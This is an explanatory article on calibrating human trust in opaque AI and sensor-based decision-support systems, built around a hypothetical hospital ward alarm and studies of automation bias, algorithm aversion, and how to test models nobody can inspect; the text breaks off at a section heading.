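# Trust calibration and opacity in AI and IoT decision-support systems

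## What decision-support systems are and what calibrated trust means

A decision-support system is software that gives advice, a score or a warning to the person who makes a decision. Doctors, pilots, judges and factory operators all use them. Many now draw on the Internet of Things (IoT), which consists of physical devices with sensors that send data over a network and may act on it. Many also use machine-learned models, which are programs that get their rules from patterns in past data instead of from a programmer. These models are often opaque, meaning that users, and sometimes the makers, cannot tell how the system reaches its output. The user still has to decide how much to rely on that output. Researchers who study trust calibration try to make the user's trust match what the system can do.

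In decision support, unlike delegation, a person makes the final decision. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes consultation, in which people seek suggestions from a system but keep full control of the final decision, from delegation, in which they let the system's answer stand. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 papers on experiments that tried to calibrate trust and found both decision aids and systems that people delegate to, which were mostly self-driving vehicles. They add that a user who grows passive and accepts whatever the system shows has more or less delegated the decision, even if the official division of labour is unchanged.

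### From the sensor to the nurse

In a hypothetical ward alarm system, hospital patients wear small sensors that measure heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen. Each sensor turns a physical signal, such as light passing through a fingertip, into numbers and sends them by radio to a receiver. The hospital network carries the numbers to a server, where software discards impossible values, marks gaps and lines the readings up in time. A model then computes a score for how likely the patient is to be deteriorating. If the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, a warning appears on a screen at the nurses' station. A nurse reads the warning, perhaps goes to look at the patient, and decides whether to call a doctor.

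The nurse sees only the end of this chain. A warning can be wrong because the model misjudged good data, a sensor slipped, the network dropped a stretch of readings or somebody chose the threshold badly. These errors may all look the same on the screen. The absence of a warning also influences the nurse. It can mean that the patient is stable, or that a sensor has a flat battery and the screen does not show it.

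### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most of this research uses a definition of trust from engineering. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve the person's goals when there is uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Both conditions matter. If the nurse could confirm every warning instantly and without effort, or if mistakes did no harm, trust in the invented ward alarm would hardly be an issue.

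Lee and See called trust an attitude to resolve a disagreement among earlier writers, who had variously defined it as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable to somebody else's actions, or the risky behaviour itself. They borrowed a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, which here means whether the user follows the system's advice. Researchers who confuse the two will attribute to trust effects that come from workload or the operator's self-confidence.

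People can rely on a system they don't trust, or trust one without acting on its advice. A nurse may think the ward alarm is nearly worthless and still call a doctor at every warning because hospital policy requires it. Her calls would look like perfect reliance, even though she would report distrust on a questionnaire. Another nurse may trust the alarm but leave a warning unanswered because a different patient needs help more urgently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust. It also points out that agreement with a system's advice doesn't prove reliance, since the user might have reached the same conclusion alone.

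Trustworthiness is how well a system performs its task in the conditions where it is used, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. For example, an alarm that works well for patients lying in bed may work badly on a ward where patients walk around. Users have to estimate trustworthiness from evidence, which Lee and See sort into performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its makers built it).

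Some scholars object to speaking of trust in machines at all. On the view that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, we only rely on objects, because trust involves attributing intentions. That is why we feel betrayed when a friend lets us down but only annoyed when a shelf breaks. But Wischnewski and colleagues also observe that users often treat automated systems as if they were people. The dispute changes little for a hospital, which needs to know what nurses expect of the alarm and how they respond to it, whether or not that expectation is called trust.

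### Calibrated trust and its two failures

Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's trustworthiness. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this on a graph, with actual trustworthiness on the horizontal axis and perceived trustworthiness on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. Trust is calibrated along the diagonal, where the two are equal. Points above the diagonal represent over-trust, which can lead to misuse, and points below it represent under-trust, which can lead to disuse. On the invented ward, an over-trusting nurse acts on false warnings without looking at the patient, or takes the absence of warnings as proof that the patient is well. An under-trusting nurse dismisses a correct warning.

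One point on a graph can hide a good deal, and Lee and See therefore added two further properties:

- **Resolution** is how finely trust follows differences in capability. It is poor if the alarm gets much worse and the nurse's trust barely moves.
- **Specificity** is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A nurse might trust the heart-rate readings more than the oxygen readings, and trust both less while the patient is walking.

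A nurse can trust an alarm exactly as much as its overall record deserves and still follow false warnings and dismiss true ones. Researchers therefore also use the term appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Calibrated trust helps people rely on a system appropriately but cannot guarantee it, because they may know how often the system errs without knowing when. No one can fully reach this ideal, since a nurse who could tell every true warning from every false one would not need the alarm.

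Two well-known tendencies push people away from calibrated trust. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and takes its clearest measurement from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise reduced the effect but did not remove it. The direction of the effect is hard to dispute, but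 its size is a poor guide to daily practice, because the system was simulated and a product that erred on 12 of 40 cases would probably not keep its credibility for long in a real clinic.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from a machine that one would accept from a person. The name comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). *Algorithm Aversion* reports five experiments, including one in which 361 participants played admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. They could also use forecasts from a statistical model based on the same data. Participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, made 15 forecasts of their own, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on 10 more students, at a dollar for each forecast that came close. Across the experiments,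 people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues explain that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after the same mistake.

Experience moved people away from the better forecaster here, so experience alone cannot be relied on to calibrate trust. Aversion to algorithms is not the general rule, though. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) discusses it alongside 2019 work by Logg and colleagues, in which people relied too heavily on algorithmic advice compared with human judgment. A hospital that installs an alarm therefore cannot assume whether its nurses will trust it too much or too little.

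### Calibrated confidence is a different thing

Engineers also use "calibrated" to describe a system's confidence, as distinct from a user's trust in it. If a model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence each and about eighty are right, its confidence at that level is calibrated. Wong and colleagues accordingly list calibration among the technical measures of a system, separately from measures of human trust such as questionnaires and observed behaviour.

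A model's confidence can be well calibrated when a user's trust in it is not, and vice versa. A model's 80% estimates may be correct about 80% of the time, but a nurse may read them as near certainty, or ignore them after the model performs badly one night. Conversely, a nurse who has worked with a badly overconfident model for a year may have learned to discount its estimates, which makes the nurse's trust well calibrated even though the model's confidence is not.

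Calibrated confidence does not make a system useful. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Even when a vendor truthfully describes a model as well calibrated, the buyer still doesn't know how staff will respond to the confidence levels it displays.

### From control rooms to AI advisers

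The idea of calibrating trust is older than the machine-learned systems people now apply it to. Wong and colleagues credit Bonnie Muir with the first study centred on trust in automation, the 1987 article *Trust between humans and machines, and the design of decision aids*. Muir proposed a model of how trust between people and machines changes over time, aiming to calibrate how much users rely on decision aids. Few others studied the subject before the mid-1990s.

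Parasuraman and Riley then supplied much of the vocabulary in *Humans and Automation* (1997). They defined misuse as over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped. They blamed disuse largely on false alarms, which multiply when designers choose an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. They also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effects on the people who work with the result. Abuse deserves more attention than it tends to get, because it makes those who build and buy the system partly responsible for misplaced trust.

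Lee and See gathered examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

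Today a decision-support system may be a language model that offers advice during a conversation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, tested one that gave doctors diagnostic suggestions while they were still questioning the patient. Access to a capable model does not necessarily improve a competent doctor's decisions. In an earlier trial that the study cites, GPT-4, a much older model, did well on the cases by itself, but doctors with access to it did not reason significantly better than doctors with conventional resources.

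Researchers disagree about whether a concept from the control room fits these newer uses. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that it has been applied too broadly. To compare trust with trustworthiness, someone must be able to tell whether the advice was correct, and the goals and options must stay fixed. Their example is a hiker whose app correctly recommends the shorter path. The path has no shelter, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and is hurt. The app was trustworthy about length, but length was the wrong criterion for choosing a path. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful where the problem is well defined, but object to its use as a general framework.

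The invented ward alarm has a mostly well-defined task, since patients either deteriorate or they do not. But if a nurse calls a doctor and the patient stays stable after treatment, nobody can be sure that the warning was right. A deterioration score also cannot determine whether to intervene at all for a patient who is close to death and has asked for peace.

### Why more trust is not the aim

Raising trust in a decision-support system helps only if trust was too low. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and wrong advice pushed their accuracy below baseline. Anything that makes people more willing to follow all advice therefore increases both the benefit and the harm. For this reason, researchers on human-machine interaction aim for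 appropriate reliance rather than trust itself, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out. On the same principle, Wischnewski and colleagues excluded studies from their survey that showed only that trust rose after an explanation, because nobody can judge whether the rise was good without information about the system's ability. In some cases it is better to lower trust, or to leave it alone and improve the system.

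This also determines the order in which a hospital with a ward alarm should work. It first finds out why nurses trust or distrust the alarm. It then establishes how safe the alarm is, even though nobody can read the model's reasoning, and checks the sensors and network that feed it. Next, it measures trust and reliance and judges whether the reliance is good enough. The hospital needs these results to know whether trust needs to rise or fall before it can sensibly choose between remedies such as displaying the model's confidence, giving explanations or making nurses think before they accept a warning. After that, it has to keep monitoring, because systems and habits change, and protect its staff and the public from people who would deliberately manipulate their trust.

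## Finding out why users trust or distrust a system

Two nurses can follow a hypothetical ward alarm equally often for different reasons. One has used it for six months and remembers what happened to the patients it flagged. The other started last week and assumes the hospital would not have bought an alarm that didn't work. If a software update makes the alarm worse, the first nurse might notice, but the second almost certainly won't.

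### What trust rests on

Lee and See identified three kinds of evidence: performance, process and purpose. A nurse learns about each in a different way. She learns about performance by watching the system work, which gives her the most direct evidence she has but is little help in conditions she has not yet encountered.

Knowing the process, or how a system works, can help users judge it in conditions they haven't seen. A nurse who knows that a sensor measures oxygen by shining light through a fingertip can work out that cold hands may affect its readings, even if she has never seen that happen. Purpose matters because a hospital may use a system for something its makers never intended. An alarm designed for patients recovering from surgery may work poorly on a maternity ward. A nurse who suspects that managers bought the alarm to save on night staff may also distrust it, however well it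 performs.

Lee and See describe fieldwork by Zuboff in which operators' trust in a new technology began with trial and error, moved on to an understanding of how it worked, and ended in something like faith. An opaque model mostly removes the middle step. A nurse can learn how a sensor works, but not how the model weighs hundreds of readings. She has to go straight from trial and error to faith, or rely on someone else's judgment.

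In *Trust in automation: Integrating empirical evidence on factors that influence trust*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies from 2002 to 2013 to learn why trust varies between people and occasions. They found three layers of variation. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, and it differs with age and culture, among other things. Situational trust depends on the circumstances. Pearson et al. (2016), for instance, set out to test the effects of workload and perceived risk. Learned trust comes from what a person knows about the particular system, by reputation or from using it.

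A nurse who checks every warning at the bedside when she has four patients may act on the warning alone when she has twelve, because she has less time, even though she trusts the alarm no more than before. If the hospital mistakes this for too much trust, it will send her for training when it should hire another nurse.

Trust in one kind of technology may also not predict trust in another. A nurse's trust in her car's navigation, for example, may have little to do with how she responds to an alarm at work. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, expected trust to depend on the domain and noted that earlier studies had not compared domains within a single experiment.

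### Cues and first impressions

Users cannot observe a system's trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI*, compare this with judging personality, as when we conclude that a talkative person in colourful clothes is an extravert. They propose that four things determine how closely a system's perceived trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness: whether a cue is relevant (actually associated with trustworthiness), whether it is available, whether the user detects it, and whether the user then uses it correctly.

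A record of how many deteriorating patients the invented ward alarm caught last year would be a highly relevant cue. If the vendor keeps the record secret, the cue is unavailable. If the hospital prints it on page 40 of a manual, nurses will not detect it. A nurse who does read that the alarm caught 80% of deteriorating patients may wrongly conclude that 80% of its warnings are right. Nurses misjudge the alarm in all three cases, but the hospital would have to respond differently to each.

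Fluency is a cue that is easy to detect but not very relevant. A colleague's hesitation is usually a sign of doubt, but a language model can write equally smooth prose whether its answer is right or wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats it as plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but its search found no study that tested this directly. A maker's brand is better evidence than fluency because firms presumably earned their good reputations, though they may have done so with other products and other patients.

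Early results can mislead users badly because there are so few of them, even though they look like the most solid cue. Suppose that 70% of the invented alarm's warnings are correct, each independently of the others. The chance that a nurse's first five warnings are all correct is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so on a ward with 30 nurses, about five would see no errors in their first five warnings. With a much better alarm, whose warnings are correct 95% of the time, the chance of at least one error in the first five is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, so about seven of the 30 nurses would see one. People quickly lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, so some nurses may well trust the poor alarm more than others trust the good one.

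Schlicker and colleagues propose that these impressions then spread, with one person's assessment becoming a cue for the next, along a chain from designers and certifiers to users. If a senior nurse makes up her mind after five warnings and tells everybody, twenty nurses may share an opinion based on five observations. Schlicker and colleagues offer this conceptual model as a framework for research and do not test it.

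### Radiologists and the ten correct suggestions

The experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), described earlier, in effect gave radiologists a good first impression of the system by showing them ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones. The suggestions were BI-RADS categories, a standard grading of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Moderately experienced readers graded 81% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 25% when it was wrong, which was almost as bad as the inexperienced readers' performance. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced readers were influenced the most.

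These figures compare cases where the system's advice was correct with cases where it was wrong. They do not compare aided readers with unaided ones, so part of the drop may come from the help that correct suggestions gave.

In the main set, 28 of the 40 suggestions (70%) were right. A system with that success rate would get its first ten answers right only about 3% of the time. The ten correct suggestions that every radiologist saw first therefore made the system look much more accurate than it was in the main set. It is impossible to say how much this mattered, because no comparison group saw errors from the start.

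Because the AI was simulated, the results concern how radiologists respond to advice labeled as coming from AI. A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham has since given ten mammography readers a commercial AI tool, six weeks after they had read without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that the test set included 14 cases in which the tool missed a cancer. In those cases, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images.

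On the 14 cases that the tool wrongly flagged, however, the readers' specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. Simple obedience to the tool doesn't easily explain this. A reader can inspect a flagged spot and dismiss it, but has no particular spot to inspect when the tool flags nothing. The sample was tiny and the researchers had deliberately included many errors, so the size of the effect should be treated with caution. The difference between how readers responded to false flags and to missing ones is more interesting, and it is a reason to ask nurses how they interpret a ward alarm that doesn't sound.

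Experience may protect people more fully in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging blood vessels) in brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable dropped from 63% to 23%. It dropped from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings.

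Some of what looks like trust in AI may just be the way people take advice when they are unsure, rather than a special faith in machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice but believed it came from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by about the same amount in either case.

### When an answer is always on offer

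Radiologists can check a suggestion against the image. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied people who had much less information to check an answer against and could always decline to answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Only some participants could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online so that the model would nearly always be wrong.

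The table gives the share of questions that participants declined to answer. They had to ask for the advice in every experiment except the last, where it appeared automatically.

| Experiment | No AI | With AI | No AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310 people) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812 people) | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
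| 3 (843 people) | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (853 people) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people who had no AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while people who had it answered 9.2% correctly. Some participants with AI must therefore have given up correct answers that they knew or would have guessed. Participants were also much more confident with AI. In the second experiment, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

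Participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for declining, so it paid to answer only if the chance of being right was above one half. People with AI asked for less advice under these rules (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the third experiment) and got more answers right, but they still hardly ever declined. In the fourth experiment they got 14% of the questions right and declined 7%, so they got 79% wrong and lost an average of 6.5 cents per question. By the same calculation, people without AI lost 0.7 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the incentives would have less effect on declining when AI was available, but they found no such interaction. The incentives made people decline a little more often in most comparisons, with or without AI.

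The questions were chosen to make the AI fail, so these results are not an estimate of how AI affects people in general. Some stronger models often got five of the six questions right. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. In that case, doing so would often be sensible.

The experiments also do not show whether participants trusted the AI or, if they did, why. Participants never saw the model's name, so its maker's brand cannot explain the effect. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the AI, that having an answer available may have made it feel easier to commit, or that fluent text may have cut short the doubt that normally makes people pause. They did not try to distinguish between these explanations.

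Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, get closer to an answer because the AI in their experiments was right about half the time. They coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, as opposed to deliberately delegating a task, as people do with a calculator. Across three experiments, 1,372 people solved short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In most trials they could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the tempting one, with a short rationale either way.

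In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. They followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell the difference. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong, counting the puzzles on which they never opened it. The 80% probably overstates how readily people would follow wrong advice on a puzzle they felt able to solve, because they chose when to ask and presumably asked more often when they were stuck.

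Incentives worked better here than in the film experiments. When people received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and immediate feedback on every puzzle, they rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. The feedback may explain much of the improvement, since it let people see the chatbot's errors, but Shaw and Nave introduced it together with the money and cannot separate the two effects. A thirty-second time limit made people less accurate but hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice (72%, compared with 75% without a limit).

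People who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI were also more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, a one standard deviation increase in trust was associated with about three and a half times the odds of following a wrong answer. Because participants filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, this result does not show that prior trust led them astray. Someone who has just relied on a chatbot seven times may well report trusting it.

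### Where distrust comes from

Other people reject advice before they have any evidence about the system. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians, 11 of which measured clinicians' existing attitudes. In two studies, those with negative attitudes agreed less often with the AI. In two others, clinicians accepted advice more readily if they believed it came from a person. One study found that prior attitudes made no difference to decisions. This is decent evidence that attitudes affect agreement, but agreement alone doesn't show whether sceptics are rejecting good advice or bad, and none of the studies tested whether attitudes affect how well clinicians perform.

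Jackson and colleagues also found that experts trusted AI less than non-experts did, or thought it less helpful, in four of the five studies that compared the two groups. Lower trust may be correct, rather than a prejudice, if an expert has less to gain from the advice.

A trusting disposition does not necessarily make people careless either. Lee and See discuss a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53% of its failures, while low scorers detected 19%. One possible explanation is that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using. This finding fits poorly with Shaw and Nave's result, and is a good reason not to use a personality questionnaire to identify "over-trusting" nurses.

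Distrust can also begin with a particular output that looks wrong. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants, with access to their CVs and an algorithm's suitability scores. The scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. After inaccurate scores, people trusted the system less and gave ratings that were further from its scores. Statistically, the feeling that the system had violated their expectations fully accounted for the loss of trust and partly for the change in behaviour.

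The causal evidence is a little weaker than this suggests. Hunsicker and colleagues originally registered perceived competence as the intermediate step, then replaced it with violated expectations while writing the paper. This kind of analysis also assumes the order of the steps, so it cannot show that people felt their expectations were violated before they lost trust. Still, the explanation makes sense, because a reader who has seen an excellent CV will notice a terrible score, whereas most people asked about the colour of a cartoon turtle have no expectation about the answer.

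This may also help reconcile the film experiments with the many findings that people use too little advice. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, for example, describes two experiments in which 89 people made less use of seven artificial advisers than they could have. Perhaps people discount advice when they have their own answer and rely on it when they don't. That can't fully explain the results, because some of the film participants dropped correct answers. But it suggests asking a nurse what she thought of the patient before the warning appeared.

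### How to interview and observe users

A hospital can learn a lot about its nurses' trust in a system from a few interviews and some time on the ward. The steps below are practical suggestions based on the experiments above, and they have not been validated as a test.

1. **Interview nurses before they first use the alarm.** Ask how many of its next ten warnings they expect to be right, and where they got that idea. Answers collected later will mix what they believed at the start with what they have since done.
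2. **Watch some shifts without asking anything.** Note what the nurse looks at between a warning and her decision, how many patients she has, and whether a rule obliges her to call a doctor. Note too whether she still checks on patients when the alarm is silent.
3. **Ask about single cases soon afterwards.** Start with what she thought before the warning, then ask what changed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents gave reasons for each change they made after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a grade, some said that the AI had pointed out something they had missed and others that they trusted it over their own first judgment. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. It is worth recording the two kinds of change separately.
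4. **Ask about the alarm in general.** Useful questions are when it was last wrong and how she found out, what would make it go wrong, and why the hospital bought it. Let her say that she doesn't know. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that merely asking for confidence ratings had encouraged people to guess, so these questions should wait until the observation is over.
5. **Compare the answers with the alarm's record.** A nurse may be relying on a poor cue, or may never have seen a good one.

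Invented answers from the ward show how the sorting might go:

| What a nurse might say | What her reliance rests on | What the hospital should check |
|---|---|---|
| "It caught three of my patients last month." | Performance | Whether three cases are typical of its record |
| "It goes by oxygen, so I ignore it when their hands are cold." | Process | Whether she is right about how it works |
| "They wouldn't have bought it if it didn't work." | Purpose and reputation | Who tested it, and on which patients |
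| "I've never liked these things." | Disposition | Whether she also rejects warnings that are right |
| "I have twelve patients. I can't check them all." | Workload | Staffing, before anything else |
| "We have to call. It's policy." | A rule, and perhaps no trust at all | What she would do without the rule |

Most nurses will give more than one of these answers, and people are not always good at explaining their own behaviour. If a nurse's explanation doesn't match her observed behaviour, the hospital should give more weight to the behaviour. It also helps if the interviewer doesn't manage the nurses and had no part in buying the alarm. Otherwise, the nurses may report the level of trust they think the hospital wants.

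## Establishing whether a system that cannot be inspected is safe

A nurse who says "they wouldn't have bought it if it didn't work" assumes that somebody at the hospital checked. With most machines, part of the check is to open them up and look inside. When nobody can read a model's inner workings, the hospital has to rely mostly on tests, which support much weaker claims than people tend to expect.

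### Where the opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) traces opacity to three sources that each need a different remedy: secrecy, users' lack of technical knowledge, and the scale of learned models.

A vendor may keep a model secret to protect it from competitors, or from people who would game it. The remedy is disclosure, either to the public or to an auditor who agrees to keep the details confidential. A hospital has the most leverage before it signs the contract. It can ask for a list of the model's inputs, the records the vendor trained it on, and all test results so far, including the bad ones.

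Other systems' code is available to users but remains opaque to them, because reading code is a specialist skill. Giving the nurses on the invented ward the alarm's source code would not help them. Burrell's remedy is education, but in practice a hospital will do better to employ someone who can read the code and explain it to everyone else.

Neither remedy works when the opacity comes from scale. Burrell's example is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Anyone can print out all of its weights, but the network does not divide the task into steps a person might use, such as looking for a horizontal bar or a closed loop. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that each node combines its inputs with weights that strengthen or weaken them, and that there are often too many nodes for a person to understand the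 whole network, even with all of it on display. Lipps and Sinthungu, in *On the Establishment of Trust*, follow Burrell in calling this kind of opacity structural, because it comes from the mathematics and not from anyone's choice to conceal. The hospital can either use a simpler model or accept the opacity and collect evidence about how the system behaves.

It helps to find out why a system is opaque. A vendor who says that the AI is too complex to explain may be right, or may be keeping secret a formula with only a dozen terms.

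### Why a passed test proves less

Suppose the ward alarm used a rule that anyone could read: warn if a patient takes more than 24 breaths a minute, or if blood oxygen falls below 92%. An engineer would only need to test it at 24 and 25 breaths and at 91% and 92% oxygen, because the rule treats 30 breaths exactly like 25. The engineer could also see that the rule never uses heart rate, so a pacemaker would not affect it.

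Testing a learned model at a few values does not show how it will behave between them. It may respond sensibly at 25 breaths a minute and at 30, but oddly at 27 if the patient also has a low temperature. Five vital signs with 20 possible levels each make 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations at a single moment, and a model that takes in the last few hours of readings has far more possible inputs. Any test covers a tiny fraction of them. Statistics can extend the result to other cases from the same conditions, but not to conditions that the test left out. Lipps and Sinthungu cite several studies in which accurate models behaved unpredictably once conditions differed from their training data, and they reject the idea that a strong benchmark score alone justifies using a system.

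A model can also pass its test for the wrong reason. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that said asthma lowered the risk of death. This was true in the records because doctors had sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. If a hospital had used the rule to send such patients home, some would probably have died.

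Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have caught this, because asthmatic patients would again have died less often and the prediction would again have scored as correct. The researchers found the problem because they could read the rule. A neural network was the most accurate model in the project, but it had learned from the same records and nobody could tell what other similar patterns it contained, so the researchers decided not to use it on patients.

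### Readable models or tested accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019) that hospitals, courts and others making serious decisions should not use an opaque model if a readable one performs as well. She says a readable one often does. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A model with three short rules about age, sex and number of past offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS.

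Rudin also rejects the popular compromise of keeping the opaque model and adding a second program to explain it. If the explanation matched the model in every case, it would be the model, and the hospital could use the explanation by itself. If it doesn't match, it is sometimes wrong, and the user can't tell when. (What such explanations do to users' reliance is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

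Her claim about accuracy is strongest for data that come in columns with clear meanings, such as age, pulse and blood pressure. She argues that so many different models predict almost equally well on a typical dataset that there is a good chance at least one is simple. The argument is weaker for images and free text, where a pixel or letter means nothing alone. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* repeats the usual view that opaque models are often the most accurate, but adds that the trade-off is less straightforward than researchers once thought.

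In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that if trials establish that a diagnostic model is accurate and reliable at a particular task, doctors may use it for that task without an explanation of how it works. Medicine has long used treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure even now why lithium steadies mood. Careful evidence of their effects justified using these drugs, and London thinks the same standard should apply to diagnostic models.

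A treatment can also do harm even when there is a good explanation for why it should work. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the sensible theory that irregular beats preceded sudden death. A large randomised trial then found more than twice as many deaths among patients on two of these drugs as among those on a placebo.

London is right that an explanation cannot replace a test, but his comparison with drugs is slightly too favorable to opaque models. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, and human bodies are fairly similar. A model depends on local practices, such as who gets intensive care and how often nurses take readings, which differ between hospitals and change without notice. Drug trial results therefore carry over to new places better than model test results do. The asthma rule would have passed a simple accuracy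 test even though it was dangerous for the hospitals' intended use.

Hospitals choosing a ward alarm can compare the performance of opaque models with that of NEWS2, a readable score widely used in Britain. NEWS2 gives points for abnormal breathing, oxygen, temperature, blood pressure, pulse and alertness, and for needing extra oxygen. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared it with five other scores on about 363,000 hospital stays. The comparison used AUC, the chance that a patient who deteriorated had a higher score than one who did not, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect ranking. A machine-learned model called eCART reached 0.895, NEWS2 reached 0.831, and the Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary product, reached 0.808.

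Compared with the readable score, which a nurse can work out on paper, one opaque product did clearly better and another slightly worse. Edelson has a financial interest in eCART, which is a reason for somebody else to repeat the comparison. A hospital should still ask every vendor for this comparison. If the alarm can't beat NEWS2 on the hospital's own patients, the hospital can accept Rudin's argument without further debate. If the alarm beats NEWS2 by a wide margin, choosing NEWS2 would mean losing real warnings, and the hospital then has to decide how much testing the alarm needs.

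### How long a test has to run

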